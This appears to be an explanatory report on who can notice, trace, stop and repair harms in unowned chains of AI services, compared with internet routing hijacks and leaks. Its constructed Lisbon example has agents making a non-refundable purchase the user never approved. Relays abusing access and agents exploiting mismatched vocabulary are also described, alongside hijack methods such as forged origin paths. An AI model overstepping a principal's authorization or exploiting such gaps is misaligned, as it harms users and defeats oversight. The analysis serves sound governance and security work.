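# Who can correct misbehavior in an unowned network of AI services

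## AI services that pass work to one another, and what correcting them involves

An AI service is a model or agent that one organization runs and others call over a network. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, act and observe the result in a loop. Such services increasingly hand parts of a task to services that other companies own, often through an intermediary that selects the recipient. Each service has an owner who can inspect it and switch it off, but nobody owns the whole arrangement or sees all of it. When the arrangement harms someone, there may be no obvious party to notice the harm, explain it, stop it or pay for it. The internet has had the same structure for decades. With nobody in overall charge, its operators have dealt with false routes, bad certificates and networks that harbor criminals. Their record is useful evidence on who can correct a network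 without an owner.

In a constructed example, a user asks an assistant to hold a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights, for at most €600, and adds that she will confirm by Friday. Company A's router forwards the request to a cheap, well-rated planning agent from company B. The agent splits the job into steps and requests a hotel service from the router, which picks one from company C. B's agent then sends C's service a short structured message: limit 600, deadline Friday, status "authorized".

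In B's documentation, "authorized" means that the user permits a hold on her card. In C's, it means that she has approved the purchase, and "deadline" means the time by which the purchase must be complete. So C's service finds a non-refundable room for €580 and sends a payment order to company D. D's payment service checks that the card is valid, the sum is under the limit and the order is marked "authorized", and then pays. The user has now paid for a room she had not decided to take, and all four companies can show that their services met their specifications.

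*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, warns that agents from different organizations can interpret fields such as "deadline" and "authorised" differently, even when they use the same message format. The report calls this failure silent because each agent acts on its own reading.

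C's hotel service is a specialist, an AI service for one kind of task. A router is a service or program that decides which AI service receives a request and forwards it; this report calls the network device of the same name an internet router. A relay is a router run by a third-party company that can read and change what passes between a user and a model provider. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relay can do this because it ends the user's connection and opens its own to the provider, which gives it the traffic in plain text. Researchers have caught some relays abusing this access. A delegation chain is the sequence of services that handle one task, each passing on what it does not do itself. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agents act, in this case the user. The four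 services and everything they connect to form an unowned network. Each service in it has an owner, but no party can see, command or shut down all of it.

### Faults, attacks and emergent misbehavior

If C's specialist had misread the month and booked April, that would be a fault in one service. An engineer with C's logs and specification could find it, and C could fix it alone. If C had instead secretly set its specialist to favor hotels that pay C a commission, that would be an attack by one service. Inspecting the specialist would again reveal the cause, but C would have a strong reason to obstruct it.

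The Lisbon booking, by contrast, is a case of emergent misbehavior, meaning harm that comes from how services interact and that nobody can find by inspecting any one of them. The harm disappears when B's agent is paired with a specialist that uses B's vocabulary, although nothing about B has changed.

No specification required B to spell out what it meant, or C to ask before buying something non-refundable. A court might well decide that one of them should have done so anyway. But calling the failure "emergent" is a claim about where its cause lies, which is a separate question from who should pay for it.

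Reid and colleagues note that a hostile agent can deliberately exploit a difference in vocabulary, and that among strangers on the open internet, agents lose the ability to tell a misunderstanding from an attack. The victim, and anyone else trying to correct the harm, therefore has to start without knowing which it is.

### The five steps of correction

Correcting misbehavior means noticing a harm, tracing its cause, stopping it, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. The steps have different requirements, and a party that can take one often cannot take the next.

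Each party sees only part of what happened. The user sees an unexpected charge, while A, B, C and D each record a completed order. If the router makes the same pairing for thousands of users, D may record a rise in disputed hotel payments, but disputes rise for many reasons, and D has no information about B. Reid and colleagues describe the general problem that each organization's logs and monitoring stay within that organization and are not combined by default.

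Tracing requires evidence that links those records, and the expertise to read it. Current protocols supply only part of the evidence. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter of the cloud data company Eon describes her firm's use of Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for handing tasks between agents. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. Eon could supply the missing information because it also ran the specialist agents on the other side of the exchange. Four companies would first have to agree on what to record, and then on who may read it.

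Stopping a misbehaving service requires a way to shut it off and the authority to do so. C could turn off its specialist, but the specialist works properly with other planning agents, and C would lose their business too. A could stop pairing B with C, even without understanding the cause. D could refuse the payments. A and D are potential gatekeepers, parties that many others must go through and that can therefore refuse service to those who break a rule. A failure among agents can also spread faster than a person can intervene. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent may act and how much it may consume, but concede that the right thresholds are hard to set.

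Repair requires money or the authority to reverse what happened. Once an action has taken effect in another organization, the one that started it cannot undo it alone and has to rely on goodwill, contract or law, all of which work at human speed. Reid and colleagues foresee a further obstacle, which is that each principal in a dispute may insist that its own agent acted correctly. In the Lisbon booking, all four companies could truthfully say this, and the hotel has sold a room in good faith.

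Preventing a repeat requires the expertise to find a better rule and the authority to make others adopt it. B and C could agree on definitions, or A could reject any message that does not fit a common format. The format would only partly help, because software can check that a message has a "status" field, but two companies can still interpret its content differently. Joint tests would catch more of these differences, but somebody has to pay for them, and much of the benefit goes to other companies' users.

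### The case for routed specialists

Companies build such chains on purpose, and some researchers expect them to be safer than one large model. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose "expert orchestration". "Judge" models grade other models on qualities users care about, such as factual accuracy or legality. A router then uses the grades to send each query to the model likely to do best at an acceptable price. Several of these researchers work at Martian, which sells model routing.

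Part of their argument is about cost. A router can try a cheap model first and call a more expensive one only if a judge scores the answer too low. They cite FrugalGPT, a system of this type that cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. They also argue that specialists are easier to fix. Retraining a general model to improve it at one task often makes it worse at others, while a specialist has a narrow range of inputs and clearer tests, so its owner can fix it without affecting the other specialists.

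Drexler (2025) calculates in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that the computation needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would train 100 models of 50 billion. Training computation grows roughly with a model's size multiplied by the amount of training text, and the best amount of text grows with size, so the computation grows roughly with the square of size. Drexler had set out the wider idea in a 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services", in which many coordinated services together provide general intelligence and no single agent needs to contain all of it.

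Quirke and colleagues argue that splitting a task creates natural points for monitoring and reduces how much any one model controls. A supervising model can review a plan before others carry it out, and an operator can replace a model that proves untrustworthy. Drexler likewise expects that people could isolate risky capabilities in separate components and constrain them, and that models from different groups could check one another. He thinks safety then becomes a matter of managing information flows, which he considers easier than preventing deception by one huge system.

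These are good arguments when one operator runs the whole chain, but they weaken when the links belong to different companies. The monitoring points still exist in the Lisbon booking, but they belong to A, B, C and D separately, and only A can swap anything out. Drexler acknowledges that safe components can create new risks when combined in new ways, and that a model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources if it specializes in orchestration. Quirke and colleagues concede that a few parties might end up controlling orchestration itself.

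How well models can check one another depends on how independent they are. Quirke and colleagues rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority of a group of independent judges, each right more than half the time, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that many specialist models will be adaptations of the same few large models, and Reid and colleagues list this shared origin as a risk.

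### How much of the network exists

Routing is the easiest part to measure. OpenRouter (2026), a relay that describes itself as sitting between agents and model providers, handled 25 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a week in May 2026. By the last full week of November it handled 250 trillion, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). OpenRouter passed requests to 131 companies that run models, up from 78 a year earlier. Customers whose pattern of use looked like an agent's sent 79% of November's tokens, though a person may be closely supervising some of those agents. In August OpenRouter (2026) announced that it was joining Stripe, a payments company. A deal of that kind would put companies A and D of the Lisbon booking under one owner, which could see both the choice of specialist and the payment.

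Links to tools have grown about as fast. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and a neutral foundation now oversees, gives AI applications a common way to reach tools and data. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP developer kits in 30 days, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but calls to MCP tools from ChatGPT users also rose, reaching 98 times their January level in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists 78,140 MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools, and ten of them account for 65% of the installs it could measure.

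A2A is the protocol closest to the Lisbon booking. An agent publishes an "agent card" with its abilities and contact details, and agents from other companies can read the card and delegate work to that agent. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations back the standard. Backing it takes little commitment, however, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) found only five of 22 AI firms using it.

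Registries, where agents would look one another up and check identities, are newer still. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will need registries that update in under a second, because the web's own directories are too slow. A changed web address can take a day to reach every user, and withdrawing a compromised certificate is also slow. One candidate registry, the Agent Name Service, has joined the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

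None of these figures measures delegation chains across companies, which still seem uncommon. In their consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organizations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. When a router passed a customer's query to a specialist, it usually included the whole original context, which makes the Lisbon misunderstanding unlikely. Parts of such a chain are in commercial use, though. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, which are still represented by humans, and since January 2026 Mastercard has let some Australian cardholders authorize an agent to complete purchases.

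### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organizations run their own agents but accept a shared set of rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one international framework. Open environments have no such framework. Agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and any common standards are voluntary.

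Under singular governance, the owner can correct a failure, although hard technical problems remain. Unowned networks belong to the federated and open tiers. The Lisbon booking could fall in either. If company A's terms bound all four companies and defined "authorized", the network would be federated, and A would have a rule to enforce and a reason to look for breaches. In the story, B and D have no agreement with each other, so the chain is open, regardless of any contracts between neighboring companies. Reid and colleagues find that for some risks at this level, no existing body is in a position to act.

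### How the internet's networks connect

The internet is made of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, each a network under one administration, such as an internet provider, a university or a cloud company. Most have contracts only with their neighbors. Each autonomous system uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbors which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, it can reach.

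Suppose a university announces its prefix, a block of internet addresses, to its provider. The provider adds its own identifying number and passes the announcement to its neighbors, which do the same. The resulting list of numbers, called the path, shows which autonomous systems a distant network's traffic should cross. A network that receives several routes to the same prefix chooses by its own policy. It usually prefers a route through a paying customer to one it must pay for, and otherwise tends to take the shorter path. If someone announces a smaller block within a larger one, routers send traffic for the smaller block to whoever announced it, however long the path.

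The operator of each autonomous system decides which BGP route announcements to accept from its neighbors and which to pass on. No central office approves these announcements, and BGP by itself doesn't check that a network has the right to the prefix it announces or that the path is true.

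## False internet routes that other networks accepted

A false route spreads the same way as a true one. Each network that accepts it passes it on to neighbors, which usually don't independently know who holds the addresses. Operators call it a hijack when a network announces a prefix it has no right to announce, and a leak when a network passes a genuine route to neighbors that should not receive it from that network. For instance, a small company that buys service from two large carriers may pass one carrier's routes to the other, and traffic between the carriers is then directed onto the small company's lines.

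### The longest-prefix rule

IPv4 addresses, the older and still widespread type, are 32 bits long. The number after the slash in a prefix is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. So 208.65.152.0/22 leaves 10 bits free and covers 2^10 = 1,024 addresses, while a /24 covers 256 and a /32 covers one.

Routers prefer the smallest address block that contains a destination. Operators call this the longest-prefix rule, because a smaller block has a longer prefix. In normal operation, the rule lets a network receive traffic for part of its address space by a separate path. But it also lets a distant network with no right to the addresses draw traffic away from their holder by announcing a smaller block. Most networks reject prefixes longer than a /24, which limits how small that block can be in practice.

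### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered YouTube blocked over a video it considered offensive. Pakistan Telecom apparently did this by discarding traffic to 208.65.153.0/24, the address range that held all of YouTube's web servers. This worked inside Pakistan. But at 18:47 UTC on February 24, Pakistan Telecom also announced a route for these addresses to one of its providers, PCCW Global, according to *YouTube Hijacking* (2008), a case study by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. PCCW passed the route on to the rest of the internet.

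YouTube announced those addresses only as part of 208.65.152.0/22, so routers preferred the more specific false /24 wherever it arrived. In *The Day the YouTube Died*, Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008) of Renesys, which monitored internet routing, counted 9 networks carrying the false route at 18:48:00, 47 at 18:48:30 and 97 by 18:49:30. By then it had reached every provider that would carry it. In another Renesys account, *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, published on CircleID, Brown estimated that a bit more than two-thirds of the internet received the false route.

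YouTube responded at 20:07 by announcing 208.65.153.0/24 itself. Both announcements now had the same prefix length, so routers chose between them by their usual criteria, such as the shorter path. About 40 providers dropped the false route within roughly a minute, but others kept sending traffic to Pakistan.

At 20:18 YouTube divided the block in two and announced 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25, which together cover the same 256 addresses. Any router that received these routes would send the traffic to YouTube. Brown and colleagues saw 25 more providers switch. But most networks never received the new routes. RIPE NCC found a /25 at only 21 of the networks that feed its monitoring service, compared with 105 for the /24.

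Filters that block false routes can also block a victim's correction. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, wrote that from his vantage point, none of YouTube's paid providers appeared to have accepted even YouTube's own /24 route. He warned operators against filters that accept only specific prefix sizes from a customer.

At 20:51 Pakistan Telecom's number began to appear twice in the path of the false route, which made the path longer, so more routers chose YouTube's route. At 21:01 PCCW withdrew every prefix that Pakistan Telecom originated, and the hijack ended after two hours and 14 minutes. RIPE NCC's records show that PCCW continued to carry routes from other Pakistani networks that reached it through Pakistan Telecom, so the withdrawal was narrower than the disconnection Brown and colleagues described.

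Days later, the head of Pakistan's telecommunications regulator was still suggesting that a "malfunction" elsewhere had probably caused YouTube's wider problems. Madory's *When Local Blocks Go Global* reports that the Indian carrier Rcom made the same mistake in June 2026, when it announced the addresses of the messaging app Telegram to block it in India and the route spread abroad.

### Four other incidents

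The best-known early case happened on April 25, 1997. Bono (1997) reports in *7007 Explanation and Apology* that his company's router, AS7007, received about 23,000 routes from a customer at 11:30 a.m. Eastern time, over a connection that had no filter. For reasons Bono could not explain, the router broke the routes into smaller blocks and erased their paths, so AS7007 appeared to be the origin of much of the internet. More than 73,000 of these routes reached another of the company's routers and set off an alarm for unusually large routing tables.

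At 11:45 the company cut its session with its provider, Sprint, and telephoned Sprint. Complaints continued, so the staff restarted the router at noon and unplugged everything at 12:15. Ten minutes later Sprint called to say that it was still seeing the routes and was about to shut down the line to the unplugged router. At 2:14 p.m. Sprint's technicians still could not clear the routes from their equipment, and some routes remained on the West Coast until about 7 p.m. Bono had an interest in showing that his company acted quickly. Freedman (1997), in *Time Frame*, told other operators that afternoon that Sprint had continued to redistribute the routes, but he was relaying the company's account.

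On June 24, 2019, DQE Communications, a provider in Pennsylvania, leaked false routes created by its "BGP optimizer", a product that splits other networks' prefixes into halves to steer traffic internally. DQE sent the routes to a customer, the metals company Allegheny Technologies, which passed them to its other provider, Verizon, which passed them to the rest of the internet. At the worst point, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, lost about 15% of its global traffic. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* reports that the company's engineers reached DQE by telephone and worked with it to stop the announcements. They also tried Verizon by telephone and email, but had received no reply more than eight hours after the leak began.

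Levy (2019) reconstructed the leak from public data in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*. It lasted from 10:34 to 12:38 UTC, and a count posted at the time put the number of affected networks at about 2,400. Three of the largest carriers, Telia, NTT and AT&T, did not accept the routes. The top carriers all connect directly to one another, so a route that arrives from one of them with another further down the path must be a leak. These three carriers reject such routes automatically.

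Cloudflare was a victim again on June 27, 2024. It uses the address 1.1.1.1 for a free service that translates website names into internet addresses. At 18:51 UTC the Brazilian network Eletronet announced that single address, written 1.1.1.1/32, as its own. A minute later another Brazilian network, Nova, leaked Cloudflare's genuine route for the block containing it, 1.1.1.0/24, to a provider that spread the route widely. Much of the traffic this attracted ended up in Eletronet's network, which discarded it.

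A /32, which is a route to a single address, should not have spread far, but one of the largest carriers accepted it as a "blackhole" request. Customers under attack use these requests to have a carrier discard all traffic to a chosen address. Eletronet had no right to request this for 1.1.1.1. The address became unreachable from more than 300 networks in 70 countries, though only a small share of users was affected (under 1% in Britain and Germany, for example). According to *Cloudflare 1.1.1.1 incident on June 27, 2024* (Herdes, Zhang and Ryan, 2024), Cloudflare opened an internal incident at 20:03. The hijack appeared to be over by 22:16, and Nova ended its leak at 02:28 the next morning.

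The August 2026 attack on the software company Softaculous was deliberate and is unusually well documented. Softaculous rents servers from Hetzner, a German hosting firm, which announced their addresses as part of 162.55.0.0/16. At 20:57 UTC on August 28, a route to 162.55.80.0/24 appeared that passed through the hosting company NexonHost and its provider Zet.net. The path ended with Hetzner's network number, falsely showing Hetzner as the origin, so the route also got past networks that check signed records of which networks may announce which addresses.

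The attacker obtained a valid web certificate for Softaculous's domains because the issuer's check of who controlled them also followed the false route. The attacker's server then sent some customers a malicious update of Virtualizor, the company's software for managing virtual machines. According to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), Hetzner acted only after Softaculous had reported the hijack and escalated repeatedly. Madory's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026) dates Hetzner's own announcement of the /24 to 08:44 on August 29, nearly 12 hours after the hijack started. Traffic stopped being diverted within minutes, but Hetzner had withdrawn its route by 14:10. The hijack returned at 19:55 and lasted until Hetzner intervened again the next morning. Madory suspects that the attacker either broke into NexonHost or was a customer exploiting gaps in its security.

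| Incident | Cause | Who noticed first | Who could stop it | What they did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS7007, April 1997 | Router fault and a missing filter | The culprit, through its own alarm | The culprit and its provider, Sprint | The culprit unplugged its equipment; Sprint struggled to clear the routes | 45 minutes to unplug; about 7½ hours until the last routes went |
| YouTube, February 2008 | A national block that leaked abroad | Apparently YouTube's staff | Pakistan Telecom and its provider, PCCW; YouTube in part | YouTube announced competing routes; PCCW withdrew the false one | 80 minutes to YouTube's response; 2 hours 14 minutes in all |
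| Verizon leak, June 2019 | Invented routes from an optimizer, which two more networks passed on | Not recorded; Cloudflare pursued it | DQE, Allegheny or Verizon | DQE stopped its announcements after a telephone call | Just over 2 hours |
| 1.1.1.1, June 2024 | A hijack by Eletronet and a leak by Nova | Cloudflare | Eletronet, Nova and the carriers that accepted the routes | Cloudflare closed two connections and contacted both networks; Nova ended its leak | 72 minutes to notice; about 3½ hours for the hijack and 7½ for the leak |
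| Softaculous, August 2026 | An attack through NexonHost | Apparently Softaculous | NexonHost or Zet.net; Hetzner by a competing route | Hetzner announced the same /24, withdrew it and announced it again | Nearly 12 hours to the first fix; 33 hours in all |

### What the victim could do alone

The strongest step a victim can take on its own is to announce a competing route, which requires nobody's permission. How well this works depends on the false route. YouTube recovered part of its traffic this way. Hetzner recovered nearly all of its own, probably because the forged path was two networks longer than the genuine one. Cloudflare did not have this option in 2024, because the false route was for a /32, the longest possible prefix, and most networks would have rejected a /32 from Cloudflare too. It could close the connections where Eletronet was handing over misdirected traffic, but the rest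 of the fix depended on other companies.

Softaculous suffered the harm but could not announce a route, because Hetzner held the addresses it used. Softaculous had to persuade Hetzner, its supplier, to act.

A network could announce all its address space as /24s in advance, making it harder for a hijacker to draw traffic with a more specific route. In 2008, Brown and colleagues calculated that if every network did this, the global routing table would grow to around 10 million entries, far more than routers of the time could handle. Even then, a hijacker could announce the same /24s and capture some of the traffic.

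The false route disappears only when the culprit withdraws it or the culprit's provider stops passing it on. The provider is often more likely to act, because the culprit may be hostile, unaware of the problem or unable to fix it. The provider is also best placed to prevent the harm, since it knows who its customer is and can list the prefixes to expect. Pakistan Telecom originated or carried fewer than 1,000 prefixes in 2008, so PCCW could have kept such a list. Verizon could have set its router to close the session with Allegheny when the number of routes exceeded a limit. Neither NexonHost nor Zet.net had registered Hetzner among the networks behind it, so a filter built from those registrations would have rejected the false /24.

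Cloudflare blamed Verizon's failure on "sloppiness or laziness". A better explanation, from Brown and colleagues, is that filtering customers "mostly helps everyone else". The provider has to maintain the lists and risks blocking a legitimate route, and it gains mainly by avoiding an occasional embarrassing cleanup.

Networks farther away can protect themselves and their own customers, as Telia, NTT and AT&T did in 2019. In 1997 one operator, John Bradley, announced that he was filtering every route originating from AS7007 until he received an explanation and an apology, in a message that Corbato (1997) quotes. This kept the bad routes out of his network but removed them from nobody else's. (Operators have sometimes gone further and jointly cut off persistent offenders, which is a separate matter.)

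Withdrawing a false route restores traffic but does not undo the damage done in the meantime. Customers who installed the malicious Virtualizor update still had it after August 30. Softaculous could not identify them because their update requests had gone to the attacker's server and never appeared in Softaculous's logs, so it had to ask every customer to check.

### Route collectors and the alarms built on them

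Most of these timelines come from route collectors, computers that record BGP announcements without carrying traffic. Networks volunteer to connect to a collector and send it the routes they are using, and the collector timestamps each change. The two large public collections are RouteViews, which the University of Oregon started, and RIPE NCC's Routing Information Service (RIS). In August 2026, RIS received routes from 368 connections, and Virtualizor's post-mortem found the hijacked route on each of them at some point.

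These records make an ordinary hijack quick to trace, because the path lists the networks involved. In *hijacked netspace*, danny (2008) told a security mailing list for operators that RIS, Renesys and a fellow operator's router all showed Pakistan Telecom as the origin and PCCW as its provider. The records are also public, and Levy published the commands he used on the 2019 data, so anyone, including Verizon, could check Cloudflare's account.

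An alarm service monitors this stream for a network and warns it of anything unexpected. The simplest alarms flag a new origin or a smaller block within the network's address space. Others flag an unfamiliar neighbor in the path, or a path that breaks the usual rule that a network does not carry traffic between two of its providers. Such services existed by 2008.

Monitoring systems usually record a false route long before anyone responds to it. A RouteViews collector recorded the false 1.1.1.1/32 at 18:52:57, 70 minutes before Cloudflare opened its incident. Cloudflare's equipment had also received the route and rejected it. Herdes and colleagues later promised to add more sources and real-time data to their leak detection. In the Softaculous case, Madory argues that an alarm should have caught Hetzner's attention, because nearly every observer saw a new Hetzner prefix arriving through one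 obscure hosting company.

### What the collectors miss

Collectors record routes rather than traffic, and only from networks that volunteer. RIPE NCC warned in 2008 that its data could not show how many sites' traffic to YouTube had been lost. In 2019 its collectors had no direct feed from Verizon, so Levy's list of 101 leaked Cloudflare routes may be incomplete. RIPE NCC's public query service also ran eight to twelve hours behind, which is soon enough for a post-mortem but too late to help during a two-hour leak. A hijack confined to a few networks might never reach a collector.

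Forged paths are a harder problem because an alarm that checks only the origin misses an attacker who puts the victim's number at the end of the path, as in the Softaculous attack. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes a campaign that switched to this method. In June the attackers used false origins to announce 13 prefixes belonging to Chinese carriers. From July 19 they kept the genuine origins and invented only the link to a provider, at one point for 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. The forged paths stayed in the public records until mid-October.

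Even a correct path can lead investigators to blame the wrong network. In July 2025 an attacker hijacked addresses of LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. The first sign was that a user's email did not arrive, which staff initially took for a routine fault. LACNIC later established that the provider carrying the false routes was itself a victim. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes the incident as a technical attack combined with social engineering, the manipulation of people.

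More sensitive alarms bring more false ones. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) examined alerts from Cloudflare's public monitoring service and found that some came from leaks lasting less than a second. At least one occurred just as a network was withdrawing a prefix, when routers briefly try whatever alternatives remain. In a May 2026 post to an operators' mailing list, a researcher accused a network of hijacking several Chinese carriers (zhong miao, in *[BGP Hijack] AS202734 hijacked multiple Chinese Carriers on May 16-17*). Another member checked and replied that the routes had never spread to the public internet and were visible on only one website, because of a filtering error at its collector.

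Detection thresholds that suit one network may not suit another. *Would You Have Noticed?* (2026) describes a detector built on RIS data and tested blind with a network's operations staff. The detector worked within one network but not across networks of different shapes.

A good alarm still has to reach someone who can act on it. In 2008, Brown and colleagues thought most networks were too poorly connected to the routing and security community to get prompt action, and advised operators to build contacts at their neighbors and providers before they needed them. In 2019, Cloudflare had engineers working in four countries and still could not get Verizon to answer.

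## Routing failures in which no network is at fault

Each incident described so far began with a route that some network should not have announced or passed on. But routing can also fail when every announcement is true and every network follows a policy that makes sense for its own business. Networks may keep changing their routes without settling, or they may settle on routes that nobody wanted.

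### The stable paths problem

Under BGP, each network chooses its own routes and chooses again when its neighbors' offers change. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) asked in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* what problem this process solves and whether it always reaches a solution.

Their model considers one destination at a time. Every other network has a list of paths to the destination that it is willing to use, ranked from best to worst, with "no route" at the bottom. It can use a path only if the next network on that path is using the rest of it. Write π(u) for the path that network u uses. The stable paths problem is to find an assignment of paths such that, for every network u:

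π(u) = the highest-ranked path on u's list that consists of a link from u to some neighbor v, followed by π(v)

If no such path exists, u has no route. A solution is an equilibrium, meaning that no network can do better by switching routes while the others keep theirs. It may not be the best outcome for the networks as a group.

### BAD GADGET

Some sets of preferences have no solution. Griffin and colleagues' example, BAD GADGET, has four networks and a destination. *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) uses a simpler ring of three networks, each with a direct link to the destination. Network 1 prefers to go through 3, network 3 through 2, and network 2 through 1, perhaps because the neighbor's link is faster. Each will use a neighbor's route only if that route is direct, so network 2 cannot go through 1 while 1 is going through 3.

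| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | direct | through 1 | direct |
| 1 | Network 1 sees that 3 has a direct route and switches to it | through 3 | through 1 (now broken) | direct |
| 2 | Network 2 falls back on its own link | through 3 | direct | direct |
| 3 | Network 3 sees that 2 has a direct route and switches to it | through 3 (now broken) | direct | through 2 |
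| 4 | Network 1 falls back on its own link | direct | direct | through 2 |
| 5 | Network 2 sees that 1 has a direct route and switches to it | direct | through 1 | through 2 (now broken) |
| 6 | Network 3 falls back on its own link | direct | through 1 | direct |

After six changes the networks are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. A different order of events would not let them settle, because no stable state exists. In a stable state, each network would go through its neighbor exactly when that neighbor goes direct. Direct and indirect networks would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

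Two networks that each prefer to reach a destination through the other can alternate between that route and the direct one. There are also two stable outcomes, since either network can go directly while the other goes through it. The networks' preferences don't determine which outcome occurs. Griffin and colleagues call this case DISAGREE.

The operators in a BAD GADGET would have trouble tracing the cause of the oscillation. Each sees a neighbor's route repeatedly appear and vanish, which a faulty router also produces. Operators can set their equipment to ignore a route that changes too often, but Griffin and colleagues point out that this only makes the oscillation run in "slow motion".

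One possible repair needs only a single network to act. When network 3 switches to the route through 2, it stops offering network 1 its direct route, although the direct link still works. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* (Wang, Schapira and Rexford, 2009) proposes that a network choose a route separately for each neighbor, from those it is willing to offer that neighbor. Network 3 could then send its own traffic through 2 and still carry network 1's traffic over the direct link. If all three networks did this, each would get its first choice. In this ring one is enough, because if network 3 did it, network 1 would stay on its route through 3 and the cycle would stop.

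### Predicting whether networks will settle

Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete. It is easy to check whether a proposed set of paths is stable, but no known method can efficiently decide every large case. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, which asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, into a routing problem. Each variable becomes a DISAGREE pair, whose two stable outcomes represent true and false. Each condition becomes a BAD GADGET that settles only if the condition holds. Anyone who could quickly decide whether a stable outcome exists could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

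This result concerns the worst case, and real routing policies may be much easier to analyze. A more immediate obstacle is that operators keep their policies private, so nobody has all the policies to check. A check could also go out of date quickly. BAD BACKUP, an example from Griffin and colleagues, has exactly one stable outcome until a single link fails, and none afterwards.

They did find a condition that rules out all such trouble, which is that the networks' preferences contain no dispute wheel. A dispute wheel is a ring of networks in which each prefers a path through the next network on the ring to a path of its own, as in BAD GADGET. Without a wheel, there is exactly one stable outcome, and the networks reach it whatever the order of messages. They still settle if links fail. The condition is stricter than necessary, since networks can settle under some sets of preferences that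 contain a wheel.

### The Gao and Rexford conditions

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, looked for rules that each network could follow without revealing its policies. They start from two kinds of contract. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic between their own customers free of charge. Routing is certain to settle if three conditions hold:

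- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- It passes routes learned from a peer or provider only to its customers.
- No network is, directly or through a chain of contracts, its own provider.

The proof goes through the networks one at a time, in two passes, and shows that each network's choice of route becomes final. The first pass starts at the destination and works upward from customers to providers. A network that has a route through a customer will use one, whatever its peers and providers offer. Its customers are lower in the hierarchy and their choices are already final, so its own choice is final too.

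The second pass works downward from the top and covers the networks without a customer route. By the time each one chooses, its providers have settled, and its peers have either settled too or have only routes that the second condition forbids them to share. Its choice depends only on choices that are already final, so it won't have to change. Gao and Rexford show that networks reach the same outcome whatever order they act in, as long as each keeps responding to updates.

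These conditions make BAD GADGET impossible. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three networks. Network 1 can then prefer the route through 3 only if 3 is also its customer. By the same reasoning, 2 must be a customer of 3, and 1 a customer of 2. Network 1 would then be its own indirect provider, which the third condition excludes.

Networks have commercial reasons to comply. Sending traffic through a customer costs a network nothing, while a provider charges for it. A network that passed one provider's routes to another would carry traffic between them for free. Networks usually buy from larger ones, so a national carrier is unlikely to be a customer of a city network. Networks have much less incentive to filter their customers' false routes.

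The third condition concerns the whole internet, though a network can follow the other two without checking it. Gao and Rexford suggest a registry that would record only which networks are providers for which others. Checking those relationships for circles would be a quick calculation and wouldn't require anyone's routing policies.

The guarantee also limits what networks can do. Feamster and colleagues proved that if every network may rank routes independently and withhold any route from any neighbor, guaranteeing stability essentially requires them to rank routes by path length. They cite a 2001 case in which the carrier PSINet ended its peering with AboveNet. AboveNet then bought service from Verio, but only to reach PSINet and its customers. To meet Gao and Rexford's conditions, Verio would also have had to treat AboveNet as a customer when choosing its own routes, although it had sold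 AboveNet only this narrow service.

### Wedgies

A wedgie is a stable routing state that the operators did not intend and that does not resolve by itself. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) gives an example with four networks. Network 1 buys its main service from network 4 and a backup service from network 2. Network 2 is a customer of network 3, and networks 3 and 4 are peers. Network 1 marks the route it announces to network 2 as "backup only" to request that network 2 use it only when no other route exists.

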